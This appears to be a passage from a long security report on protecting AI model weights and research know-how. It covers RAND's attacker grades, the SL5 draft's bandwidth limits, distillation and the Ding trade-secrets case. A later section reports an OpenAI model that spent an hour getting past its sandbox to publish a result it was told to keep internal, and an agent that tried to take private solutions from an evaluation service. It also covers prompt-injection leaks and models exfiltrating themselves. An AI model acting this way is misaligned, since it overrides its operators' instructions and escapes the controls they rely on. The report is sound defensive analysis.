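| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The score applies to one operation against one target, an average technology company with widely available defences, equivalent to SL1, the lowest of RAND's five security levels. If a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the experts assumed that the company had that defence.

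An attack succeeds if it brings the intruder closer to the weights. The 5 for social engineering at OC3 means that a syndicate has a better than 80% chance of gaining some useful access by deception. It may still need to find the servers, gain further rights and get a very large file out, so reading the 5 as the chance of theft would greatly exaggerate the danger from any one vector. But an intruder can choose among many vectors and try again, so a low score in one row doesn't make the company safe.

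Each score also combines three conditions: the weakness exists, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to accept the cost and risk. The low scores for a military takeover are probably due largely to the last condition, since a major state could physically seize a data centre but would seldom want the consequences.

Each row's score reflects the actor in the grade who is best at that attack. The OC3 column is therefore a composite of different attackers, and may give an insider's chance of success in one row and a syndicate's in the next.

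### Where the experts disagreed

Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks without a number. RAND revised its estimates over several rounds and in workshops, then settled on values roughly in the middle of the experts' opinions.

The experts largely agreed about familiar digital attacks, such as stolen credentials and unpatched software. They disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and unusual access to data. They differed particularly over side-channel attacks and whether anyone has a ready supply of zero-days. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the numbers are least certain for the attackers who could do the most harm.

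Most experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific vectors were. They also broadly agreed that insiders are a serious risk. RAND put an asterisk on all five AI-specific vectors, and on social engineering and password cracking, because the nature of these attacks could change very rapidly.

RAND argues that its scores may be too low, because there are presumably attacks that the experts hadn't heard of. But the way RAND filtered opinions could have biased the scores upward. It discarded any opinion that existing evidence contradicted, such as a claim that a group couldn't carry out an attack it had already carried out. This rule is sensible, but a past success can refute a low score much more easily than any record can refute a high one.

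### From scores to security levels

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, should protect against the grade of the same number. To decide where a measure belongs, RAND looked for the lowest grade that scores above 1 on the attack the measure is meant to stop. Side-channel attacks score 1 up to OC3 and 2 at OC4, so protection against them starts at SL4. Applying that rule to all 38 rows gives the following counts:

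| Level | Should stop | Vectors scoring above 1 | Added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | 10 | 10 |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | 15 | 5 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | 29 | 14 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading institutions | 37 | 8 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | 38 | 1 |

(RAND's text counts eight vectors that become feasible only at OC4 or OC5. Its table of scores has nine.)

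The list of attacks grows most at SL3, which adds bribery, extortion and several forms of physical access. A company moving up from SL2 therefore has to start worrying seriously about its own staff and buildings. SL5 adds only a military takeover, but 24 of the 38 scores are higher at OC5 than at OC4. Most of the extra work at SL5 therefore goes into stopping the same attacks when a much more capable team carries them out.

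RAND started from the rule but also considered how measures work together and whether a second layer would hold if the first failed, and it revised the lists with the experts. At SL1, the measures include multifactor login, access logs and the data centres of ordinary cloud providers. At SL2, the company keeps weights off local devices, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system, and monitors copies of the weights across its network.

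When RAND (2024) announced the study, it recommended several measures for companies to adopt first, including keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and running an insider-threat programme. It judged all of these measures feasible within a year, though none was widely used.

The method has two weaknesses. An attack scored 1 can have a nearly one in five chance of success, yet the rule counts it as infeasible. All the scores also assume a target at SL1, so they don't measure how much a company reduces its risk by reaching SL3. RAND's claim that each level will probably hold against its grade of attacker rests on expert judgement, and nobody has publicly tested it against a real OC4 or OC5 operation. RAND is more cautious about the top level than the others, defining it as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most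 such operations.

RAND said the levels were benchmarks to inform a security team's decisions, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, so an auditor would need more exact criteria.

### SL3 as a list of controls

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) supplies that detail for one level. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue, against organised cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 highly feasible attack vectors, and RAND designed them so that a company could introduce them step by step in six to 12 months. Only 29 vectors score above 1 for OC3 in the 2024 table, so RAND has presumably rescored some vectors or drawn up the list differently.

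Many controls in SP 800-53 have blanks for the organisation to fill. One control, for example, requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access and to rescreen them at intervals it chooses. An overlay fills in these blanks and adds guidance for a particular kind of system. The SL5 draft's overlay sets the rescreening interval at 18 months for staff with basic access and 13 months for those with the most sensitive access.

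An overlay saves work for a company that already follows the catalogue, because its security team can focus on what is new. It is much less useful to a company starting from nothing. In January, NIST (2026) was developing its own overlays for AI systems and proposed to assume that users already had its moderate baseline of controls in place. A start-up could implement everything in such an overlay and still lack ordinary protections from the baseline.

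### SL5 and the automated laboratory

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest level. It was written by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose contributors include security staff from frontier laboratories. The group wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 therefore concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and processors with new security features.

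The draft takes its adversary directly from OC5, and its primary use case is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that at that stage, a model's value comes increasingly from doing research inside the company and less from serving customers. A rival state would then have strong reasons to steal the model or prevent the laboratory from using it.

This changes an assumption of RAND's 2024 study, which was that companies needed to keep their models available online to customers. That need limits how far anyone can isolate the models. A model that works mainly for its own laboratory can run on a network with no outside connection, and the draft requires such a network.

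The draft also covers more than RAND did. It aims to protect research, software, and the models' inputs and outputs as well as the weights, and to preserve integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. It has rules for screening incoming data, and it treats a model that sabotages research or tries to copy itself out as a distinct kind of insider threat. Version 0.1 has no measures specific to such a model, because defences against states are expected to cover much of the same ground.

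Inside the isolated network, the weights sit in Weight Enclaves, separate zones for systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave occupies a single facility and runs only code that the laboratory has tested and signed. Its processors encrypt data passing between them, and shielded racks block radio emissions. Nobody may take a wireless device into the rooms that contain this equipment.

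For a research agent, this would mean running the powerful model in an enclave and the experiments it designs in confined environments on the wider network. The draft suggests that the model could send out only a high-level plan, which less capable models would carry out. An agent that now edits a file and sees the result in seconds might have to pass many of its actions through a narrow, monitored link.

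Parts of the design can't be built with available hardware. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell processors depend on the host computer's processor to isolate memory and verify code, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A laboratory that wants more secure chips has to persuade the manufacturer to make changes before the chip design is final.

### Why the draft limits outbound traffic

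The draft's most distinctive protection is the bandwidth limit, which relies on the size of the weights. The time needed to send a model out is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by the speed of the link.

A model with one trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each occupies one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An intruder sending it out at 1 gigabit per second would need about 2.2 hours, so a theft could begin and end in one night. At 1 megabit per second, the same transfer would take about 93 days.

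Even a slow link of one megabit per second can carry 125,000 characters, or around 20,000 English words, every second. That is far more than a team of researchers could read, though it might limit a busy system of agents. The draft suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and summarising results before they leave the enclave.

Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the intruder. The limit would slow a model trying to copy itself out as much as it would slow a foreign agency, and nobody would need to determine which was responsible. Under the draft, each laboratory sets its own speed limit according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

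The protection weakens as the material gets smaller:

| What leaves the enclave | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same model compressed to 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| Ten billion parameters at 8 bits | 10 GB | 80 seconds | 22 hours |
| One million answers of 1,000 words | About 6 GB | 48 seconds | 13 hours |

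These times assume that the thief has the whole link. If monitoring restricted the thief to 1% of a 1-megabit link, stealing the trillion-parameter model would take about 25 years. But at full speed, a thief could copy out a small model within a day, or enough text to help train an imitation. The draft acknowledges that the limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where it isn't. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive.

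Such a limit would greatly slow a laboratory that trains one model at several sites. During training, each site calculates a correction for every weight, called a gradient, and the sites must regularly combine their gradients. A full set of gradients can be about as large as the model. In that case, a limit that delays a thief by 93 days would delay each legitimate exchange by about as long.

The draft proposes carrying anything too large for the link on encrypted physical media. One terabyte delivered by courier every day averages about 93 megabits per second, nearly a hundred times the speed of the capped link. But the sites would combine their work only once a day, whereas ordinary training does this continually. As a speculative example, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts, might work with a daily exchange.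 They concede that distributed training may be infeasible under the rule.

They also leave open whether the rule is necessary. If encrypted links between sites could withstand attack by a leading state, a laboratory might not need couriers, and the draft includes a request for evidence on this. For now, SL5 seems practical for a model that fits in one facility but doubtful for one that doesn't. The rule would be hardest on a laboratory that needs several sites to get enough electricity.

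### Few known thefts, many reports of distillation

In 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The public record has grown little since. In autumn 2026, Alexandra Alper reported for Reuters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that there were few known cases of hostile actors stealing weights, but that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of Chinese companies, such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, distilling their models.

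In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China went further, finding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. By "extracted", the committees seem to mean what RAND calls distillation, since reconstructing a large model's weights from its answers would be far harder.

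Events since 2024 appear at first to be the opposite of what RAND's scores that year suggested. Distillation scored only 2 at OC3 and OC4, but companies now report it repeatedly. Social engineering and supply-chain attacks scored 4 or 5, but almost no known thefts of weights have followed.

The mismatch arises partly because RAND scored the chance that a single operation would succeed, while the reports count attempts, and a company with many accounts can keep trying. The reports come mostly from companies whose models others are copying, and those companies compete with the ones they accuse. The reports show that distillation is common, but they are weaker evidence of how much ability each attempt transferred, because the accused companies also have their own data, staff and methods.

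Even so, the score of 2 for OC3 now looks too low. RAND had marked it with an asterisk to warn that it might not last. A laboratory updating the table should probably raise it, and should treat distillation separately from theft when choosing defences. Enclaves and bandwidth limits protect the weights, but a distiller needs only the model's answers, which a company provides when it sells access.

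Few thefts are known, and there are several possible reasons. Frontier laboratories may have much better security than the average company in RAND's table. An intruder may succeed at one step and fail at the next. Some rivals may not bother to steal weights if distillation gives them enough at lower risk.

There may also have been thefts that nobody detected. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The lack of reported thefts is some evidence that few hobbyists or activists have succeeded, because they might well post a famous model online, where everyone would notice. But a state would want to use a stolen model in secret, so the public record would look the same whether or not it had succeeded.

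Ro Khanna, a congressman from Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the Select Committee on China, tried to fill this gap in autumn 2026. He wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' weights. He also asked how the companies defend against such attempts. Khanna warned that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity.

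Alper reported that neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to requests for comment. Detailed answers would be valuable, because even a count of failed attempts would show which of the 38 vectors attackers actually use against AI laboratories. But they would omit any intrusion the companies had missed, and according to RAND, most advanced, long-running intrusions go undiscovered for years.

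## Research know-how: RAND's 2026 study and the Google trade-secrets case

A limit on outgoing traffic protects model weights because the file is enormous. It does little for research know-how, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems, because a valuable method may fit in a few sentences. RAND's July 2026 study of how to protect know-how extends the attacker grades and security levels from RAND's 2024 work on weights. One of the study's examples is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing trade secrets.

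### What counts as know-how

RAND's term is "algorithmic insights". It defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or other desirable features, and sorts them by the stage at which they apply:

- Pretraining and training-time insights change how developers design and train a model. Examples are the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and better ways to filter training data.
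- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer.
- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. They include scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.

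Scaffolding, the program that runs research agents, matters even to a university group with no model weights of its own, because the scaffolding may be the group's main invention.

The definition leaves out model weights, raw datasets, compute and anything already public. But it seems to cover failures, since RAND's scheme for coding the expert discussions mentions the importance of knowing what doesn't work. If so, the Dublin agent's log of roughly a hundred hypotheses would be know-how, including the dead ends, because a rival who read it could skip them.

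Size, access, medium and observability determine how exposed an insight is. Transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it.

| Property | Question to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Size | How much information does it take to convey? | One person can memorise a trick, but not tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Who needs it to do their job? | Each extra person is another possible leak |
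| Medium | Is it in code, documents, slides or someone's head? | The medium determines which attacks can reach it |
| Observability | Can outsiders infer it from the product? | Rivals can copy a visible feature without stealing anything |
| Transferability | Does it work on other models and hardware? | A method that works widely is worth more |
| Shelf life | How soon will it be obsolete, or someone else find it? | The advantage may last for weeks or for years |

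The same insight often exists in several forms. A training recipe may be in a code repository, an internal document and its developers' memories, so an attacker could get it by breaking into a server, stealing a file or talking to a developer. For this reason, RAND doesn't match individual controls to types of insight. It also sees no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. The idea behind the transformer, for example, was very valuable but compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

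### What a thief gains

Someone who steals weights gets one model that works immediately on suitable hardware, while someone who steals a method gets no model but can use the method in every model they build afterwards.

RAND gives an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At this rate, a developer whose methods were 16 months out of date would need four times as much compute for the same result, and stealing up-to-date methods could save three-quarters of it. But the estimate averages over many improvements, and a single stolen method would seldom provide 16 months of progress.

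A method is useful only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it. RAND cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that clever methods can make up for weaker hardware, but DeepSeek still needed a lot of hardware, on which analysts estimate it spent well over $500 million in total. The $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported spending on compute for one model covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments.

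A thief without those resources could sell the method to someone who has them. To judge how bad a theft of know-how would be, a laboratory therefore needs to consider who is likely to end up with it. RAND doesn't estimate the impact of any particular theft, and leaves each organisation to decide which insights are worth protecting.

### Twenty experts and a gap score

RAND's main evidence came from a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by completing worksheets in their own time. RAND also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature for past thefts, and later collected comments on a draft.

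Expert participants judged how feasible each attack was for each of RAND's five attacker grades, OC1 to OC5, and how well defences would work against it. RAND compared the two judgements to get a gap score. For example, if participants rated an attack highly feasible for a crime syndicate and the proposed defences weak, the security level meant to stop syndicates needed stronger measures. A gap in the other direction suggested that a level's requirements were excessive.

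The resulting list has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as the 2024 study. RAND marks six as new:

- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks insights
- risks from former employees
- elicitation, or drawing information out of someone in conversation
- surveillance from outside a building
- surveillance from inside it
- shoulder surfing, or reading a screen over someone's shoulder

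The count of six probably understates the change. The category for unusual access to data or networks has grown from three vectors in 2024 to nine, but RAND marks only two of the nine as new. Many of the additions involve watching or listening, which would be impractical for copying terabytes of weights but can be enough to capture a diagram on a whiteboard.

### People, passwords and helpful assistants

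The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence, or spying through people, as the most serious kind of threat. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction and getting a trained agent hired. It also includes elicitation, which means drawing out information in conversation, often without the victim realising it. For example, a stranger at a conference dinner might ask about training stability, and a researcher used to open discussion might answer.

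The experts judged that even a lone amateur (OC1) could feasibly attack through exposed credentials, misconfigured systems, social engineering, former employees or compromised software packages. RAND attributes this mainly to defenders' mistakes. It cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

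Internal AI tools create a newer problem. A company may give a coding assistant access to its whole codebase so that it can answer any question. An employee who isn't allowed to open the training team's repository can then still learn how the training code works by asking the assistant. This can happen without a malicious employee or a misaligned assistant.

Outsiders can exploit the same arrangement. RAND cites a flaw that researchers demonstrated in GitHub Copilot Chat in 2025, which let an attacker use prompt injection to extract source code and keys from private repositories.

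Limiting an assistant to the files its user may open won't protect restricted material that the company has used to train the model, because the model may reproduce that material for anyone. RAND therefore recommends reviewing the risks before any such training and keeping the resulting model within the same security boundary as the material.

In an AI-driven research system, the same problem extends to the agents' memory. An agent that reads every project's logs to plan the next experiment could put one team's unpublished method into another team's code.

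### Weaknesses in the evidence

RAND's study does not include the full feasibility scores. It refers readers to Appendix D for them, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, and the list of tables has no table of scores.

The omission of the scores makes some claims hard to check. According to RAND's summary, participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible at every attacker grade, but in the 2024 study, bribery scored only 1 out of 5 for OC1 and OC2. Either the experts now think that amateurs can bribe AI researchers, or the summary generalises from easier attacks such as approaching a former employee. The second explanation seems more likely, but confirming it would require the scores.

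The meaning of the scores is also unclear, because RAND describes the ratings in two ways. In its description of the method, RAND says experts gave yes-or-no ratings, which it then combined and converted to a five-point scale. In its chapter on attack vectors, it says they rated each attack from 1 to 5. If the ratings were yes or no, a high score means that most experts thought an attack was feasible, which doesn't mean it is likely to succeed. A laboratory shouldn't treat these scores as probabilities.

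The group was heavily weighted towards security. RAND lists four participants with expertise in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in human intelligence attacks, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The specialists were well placed to describe how secrets leak, but less so to judge which methods would be most valuable to a rival or how much research would slow down if colleagues couldn't talk freely.

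The workshop also took place 14 months before publication, and the list of 44 attack vectors has little on autonomous agents. RAND's scheme for coding the discussions includes "misaligned AI exfiltration", in which an AI system leaks information because of its own unintended behaviour. None of the vectors specifically covers this, so a laboratory that runs research agents should add it to the list.

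None of this casts much doubt on the broad finding that know-how leaks mainly through people and ordinary mistakes. The participants agreed strongly on it, and it makes sense because researchers have to know their methods to use them. The finer comparisons between attackers are less reliable.

### Compartmentalisation and its cost

A laboratory can't lock all its know-how in one place, so RAND's main defence is compartmentalisation. The laboratory divides its know-how into separate areas, and each person can see only the ones they need for their work.

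Cutting the number of people who know a method should reduce the risk of a leak under most assumptions. Suppose that each person who knows the method has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With 20 people, it is about 18%. The 1% is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, because one careless habit can spread through a whole team.

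RAND sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the attacker grades in the same way as its levels for weights. They add to the protections for weights. To show how the levels differ, RAND imagines a company whose training team has found a recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

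| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her account or her team's systems gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She reads the full recipe in the training team's repository | The recipe, and whatever else any employee can open |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A cleared colleague writes a summary that omits the techniques and sends it through a logged channel | The same, and unusual requests for more trigger an alert |
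| ISL4 | Two people approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark unique to her copy | The same, but the mark can identify the source of a leak, and the training team's files have separate encryption keys |
| ISL5 | Two researchers write the summary in an isolated building, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it over on removable media | The same, with no network link to the training team |

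Dr Chen faces a short delay under ISL2. RAND expects ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, and considers ISL3 manageable for companies used to handling sensitive work. At ISL3, a company also labels documents by sensitivity, monitors staff for unusual behaviour and bans personal devices from AI research.

At ISL4, staff need approval for travel abroad, those with access to the most sensitive insights must report relationships that could expose them to pressure, and the company reviews what they publish. Developers working with sensitive insights can't use coding assistants that send data to an outside company, so many current research agents would have to run on the laboratory's own machines. At ISL5, nobody can work on protected methods from home, and some staff may have to live on site.

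The more serious harm is to the research itself. At ISL5 Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she can't ask them a follow-up question over lunch. If the summary leaves out a detail that would have changed her plans, neither team may ever notice. RAND acknowledges that keeping people to a single compartment is particularly hard in AI research, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

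The experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the upper levels would justify the expense in particular organisations, though most on both sides accepted that security was needed and that strong security would be expensive. Some participants from conventional cybersecurity also questioned physical measures such as soundproofing, which most of those from the intelligence world considered essential against states. RAND didn't measure how much any level slows research, so a laboratory has to guess how much its own work would slow.

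Research agents would need compartments too. An agent with access to every compartment is equivalent to an employee with the same access, and it can search all of them in minutes. A laboratory at ISL3 or above would probably need separate agents for each area, with separate memories and logs. It would then lose some of the benefit of an agent that can connect results across projects.

### The Ding case

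Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's summary of the March 2024 indictment, his job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform, and the AI models that ran on them. He copied files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files. By February 2025 the US Department of Justice had raised the figure to more than 1,000, covering seven categories of trade secret. Its announcement of the January 2026 verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, describes more than 2,000 pages covering Google's custom AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. As plain text, 2,000 pages come to about 6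 megabytes, which would take less than a minute to send, even over a one-megabit-per-second link.

By around June 2022, while still at Google, Ding was discussing a post as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and by early 2023 he was founding his own company in China. He told potential investors more than once that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his personal computer in December 2023 and resigned within two weeks.

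The Department's account of the verdict doesn't explain how the theft was discovered, but the copying itself seems to have gone unnoticed. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes the Department's explanation of the method. The engineer allegedly pasted material from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. The PDFs didn't trigger Google's data loss prevention software, which is meant to detect confidential material leaving a network.

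The jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of the espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he did so because the evidence was too weak to show that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government.

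The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, Chhabria said the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect the seriousness of the theft. Ding also has to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* puts it at $25,000. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that the State Department sanctioned his business network in October, while he was appealing.

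### Where Ding fits in RAND's scheme

Ding's access puts him in OC3, the grade that RAND gives to insiders as well as crime syndicates. He would rank much lower on technique alone, since the alleged method required only a notes application and a cloud account. OC4 might have been the better grade if a court had found that he was working for a Chinese intelligence agency, but the judge found no sign that his colleagues in China had government ties.

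The Google defendant's place in RAND's list of attack vectors is less clear. RAND cites the case, without naming him, as an example of the risk from former employees, but he copied the files while he worked at Google and was authorised to open them. Bribery doesn't fit well either, because prosecutors haven't said that anyone paid him to start copying. RAND says it treats insider threats as a distinct category of attack, but none of its nine categories has that name. A laboratory using the list should add current employees who copy material on their own initiative.

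The stolen material also only partly fits RAND's definition. Software that coordinates thousands of chips is clearly know-how about training AI systems, but chip designs are closer to compute, which RAND excludes. The case is therefore better evidence of how employees steal than of which research methods thieves want most.

Several of RAND's controls might have stopped him. ISL3 includes data loss prevention, which Google already had. It also limits copying text into unapproved applications, which would have blocked the alleged first step. At ISL4 the operating system marks every file derived from a sensitive one, so a PDF made from copied notes should still carry the restriction. Compartments might have reduced the number of secrets he could reach. But someone who writes software for a whole supercomputer may need to know about its chips, network and scheduling, and dividing that knowledge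 among several people would have made the job harder.

The case supports RAND's warnings about insiders and simple methods, though one prosecution cannot show how common such thefts are. Prosecutors could trace Ding's uploads because he copied files. If he had memorised one good idea and described it to his new colleagues, there might have been no record to show a jury. RAND's experts worried most about leaks in casual conversation, which are also the least likely to appear in court, so the evidence for them still comes mostly from the experts themselves.

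## Generated results: unpublished findings that leak or are disputed

Ding took material that Google already knew was valuable. An AI-driven research system also produces new findings, proofs, designs and manuscripts, sometimes overnight. One of them may be worth stealing before anyone at the laboratory has read it. In 2026, one company's agent published a result it had been told to keep internal, and another company faced questions about whether its agents' discovery was new.

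### The result an agent posted to GitHub

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed several failures by an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known geometry problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible.

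The model devised PowerCool, a new way of lowering the learning rate (the size of each correction during training) towards the end of a run. PowerCool improved the result significantly. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit results as a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone can read on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending about an hour getting past the sandbox's restrictions before opening the pull request.

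OpenAI closed the request quickly, but several contestants had already seen it. Six successive records, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 set one of them while the company Prime Intellect was testing it on the same contest. The leak probably did OpenAI little harm, since PowerCool was an entry in a public contest, but it could not be undone, and the same would have been true of a leaked drug candidate.

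A threat model that covers only outside thieves would miss this leak, because nobody broke in or set out to steal anything. Stricter file permissions wouldn't have helped, since the agent had invented PowerCool and needed access to it. A bandwidth limit wouldn't have helped either, because the method takes so little data to transmit.

The conflicting instruction came from outside the trust boundary, and the agent followed it over the operator's own. This resembles prompt injection, except that the contest's organisers meant no harm. Journals, data archives and benchmarks all publish submission instructions, so research agents will often read instructions to make something public.

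OpenAI blames the model's persistence, because earlier models stopped trying to post when the sandbox blocked them. It also found that its models retained instructions less well over long sessions. Reminders might prevent a repeat if the model had lost track of the Slack instruction. If it instead gave priority to the contest's rules, the operator would need to make clear whose instructions come first.

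OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the failures it had seen, trained the model to keep following instructions over long sessions, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low-severity. It then restored limited access.

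The replays are encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI gives no counts and a replayed model may not repeat its original action. For unpublished results, allowing the monitor to pause a session is probably the most useful change, since an alert after the upload comes too late to prevent the leak.

The same disclosure describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation service. So a laboratory's agents can take other people's results as well as release the laboratory's own.

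### The enzyme dispute

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with discovering an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system occurs in viruses that infect bacteria and includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and a run of repeated DNA beside the enzyme's gene. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

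*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how scientists asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Its agents worked without human input for 21.5 hours, over 949 sessions, and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It compared the pattern with known systems and searched the literature before filing its report. Anthropic hasn't yet shown that the enzyme is active.

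Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years, though it hadn't published its findings. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report, says he came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes them.

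Mestre and his colleagues had used Claude for three years to write code, draft manuscripts and do administrative work. He gave it drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. Anthropic's agents had supported their finding with data from a 2022 infection experiment. Mestre said his group had analysed the same data a year earlier and shared that unpublished work with Claude too.

Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier published work describing the system. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He finds it more plausible that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the announcement suggested.

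The similarity between the findings is weak evidence of a leak. Both groups were looking for the same kind of enzyme, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers already knew about these systems. A model could also have learned about the enzymes from the 2023 patent application, which may already have been public because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing. But that would explain only part of the claimed discovery. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims credit for recognising the repeats beside it.

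In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts as evidence that Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA. They also found signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence supports Anthropic's account of what happened during the search. But a transcript can't show what the model learned in training or what the scientists already knew when they wrote the brief. The scientists gave the agents five example enzymes and didn't publish their exact prompts.

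Whoever is right, the dispute points to two threats that belong in a threat model.

Confidential material given to an AI system can reappear in its outputs to other users. This could happen if a provider trained a model on customers' conversations, or if agents working for different teams shared a memory. The owner would struggle to prove the leak, because the model would probably reword the material and the provider would hold most of the evidence. Before sharing unpublished work with an AI system, a research group should check what its contract says about training and storage, and keep the most valuable details out of prompts where it can.

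Missing records of who contributed what are a repudiation problem in STRIDE terms, and they can harm even a laboratory that has done nothing wrong. If Anthropic's agents found the system independently, the company's best defence would be a dated record of the prompts, training data and human decisions that outsiders could inspect. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures from Mestre that seem to show he used Claude extensively in his research, but these records can't show what happened to the material afterwards.

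### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

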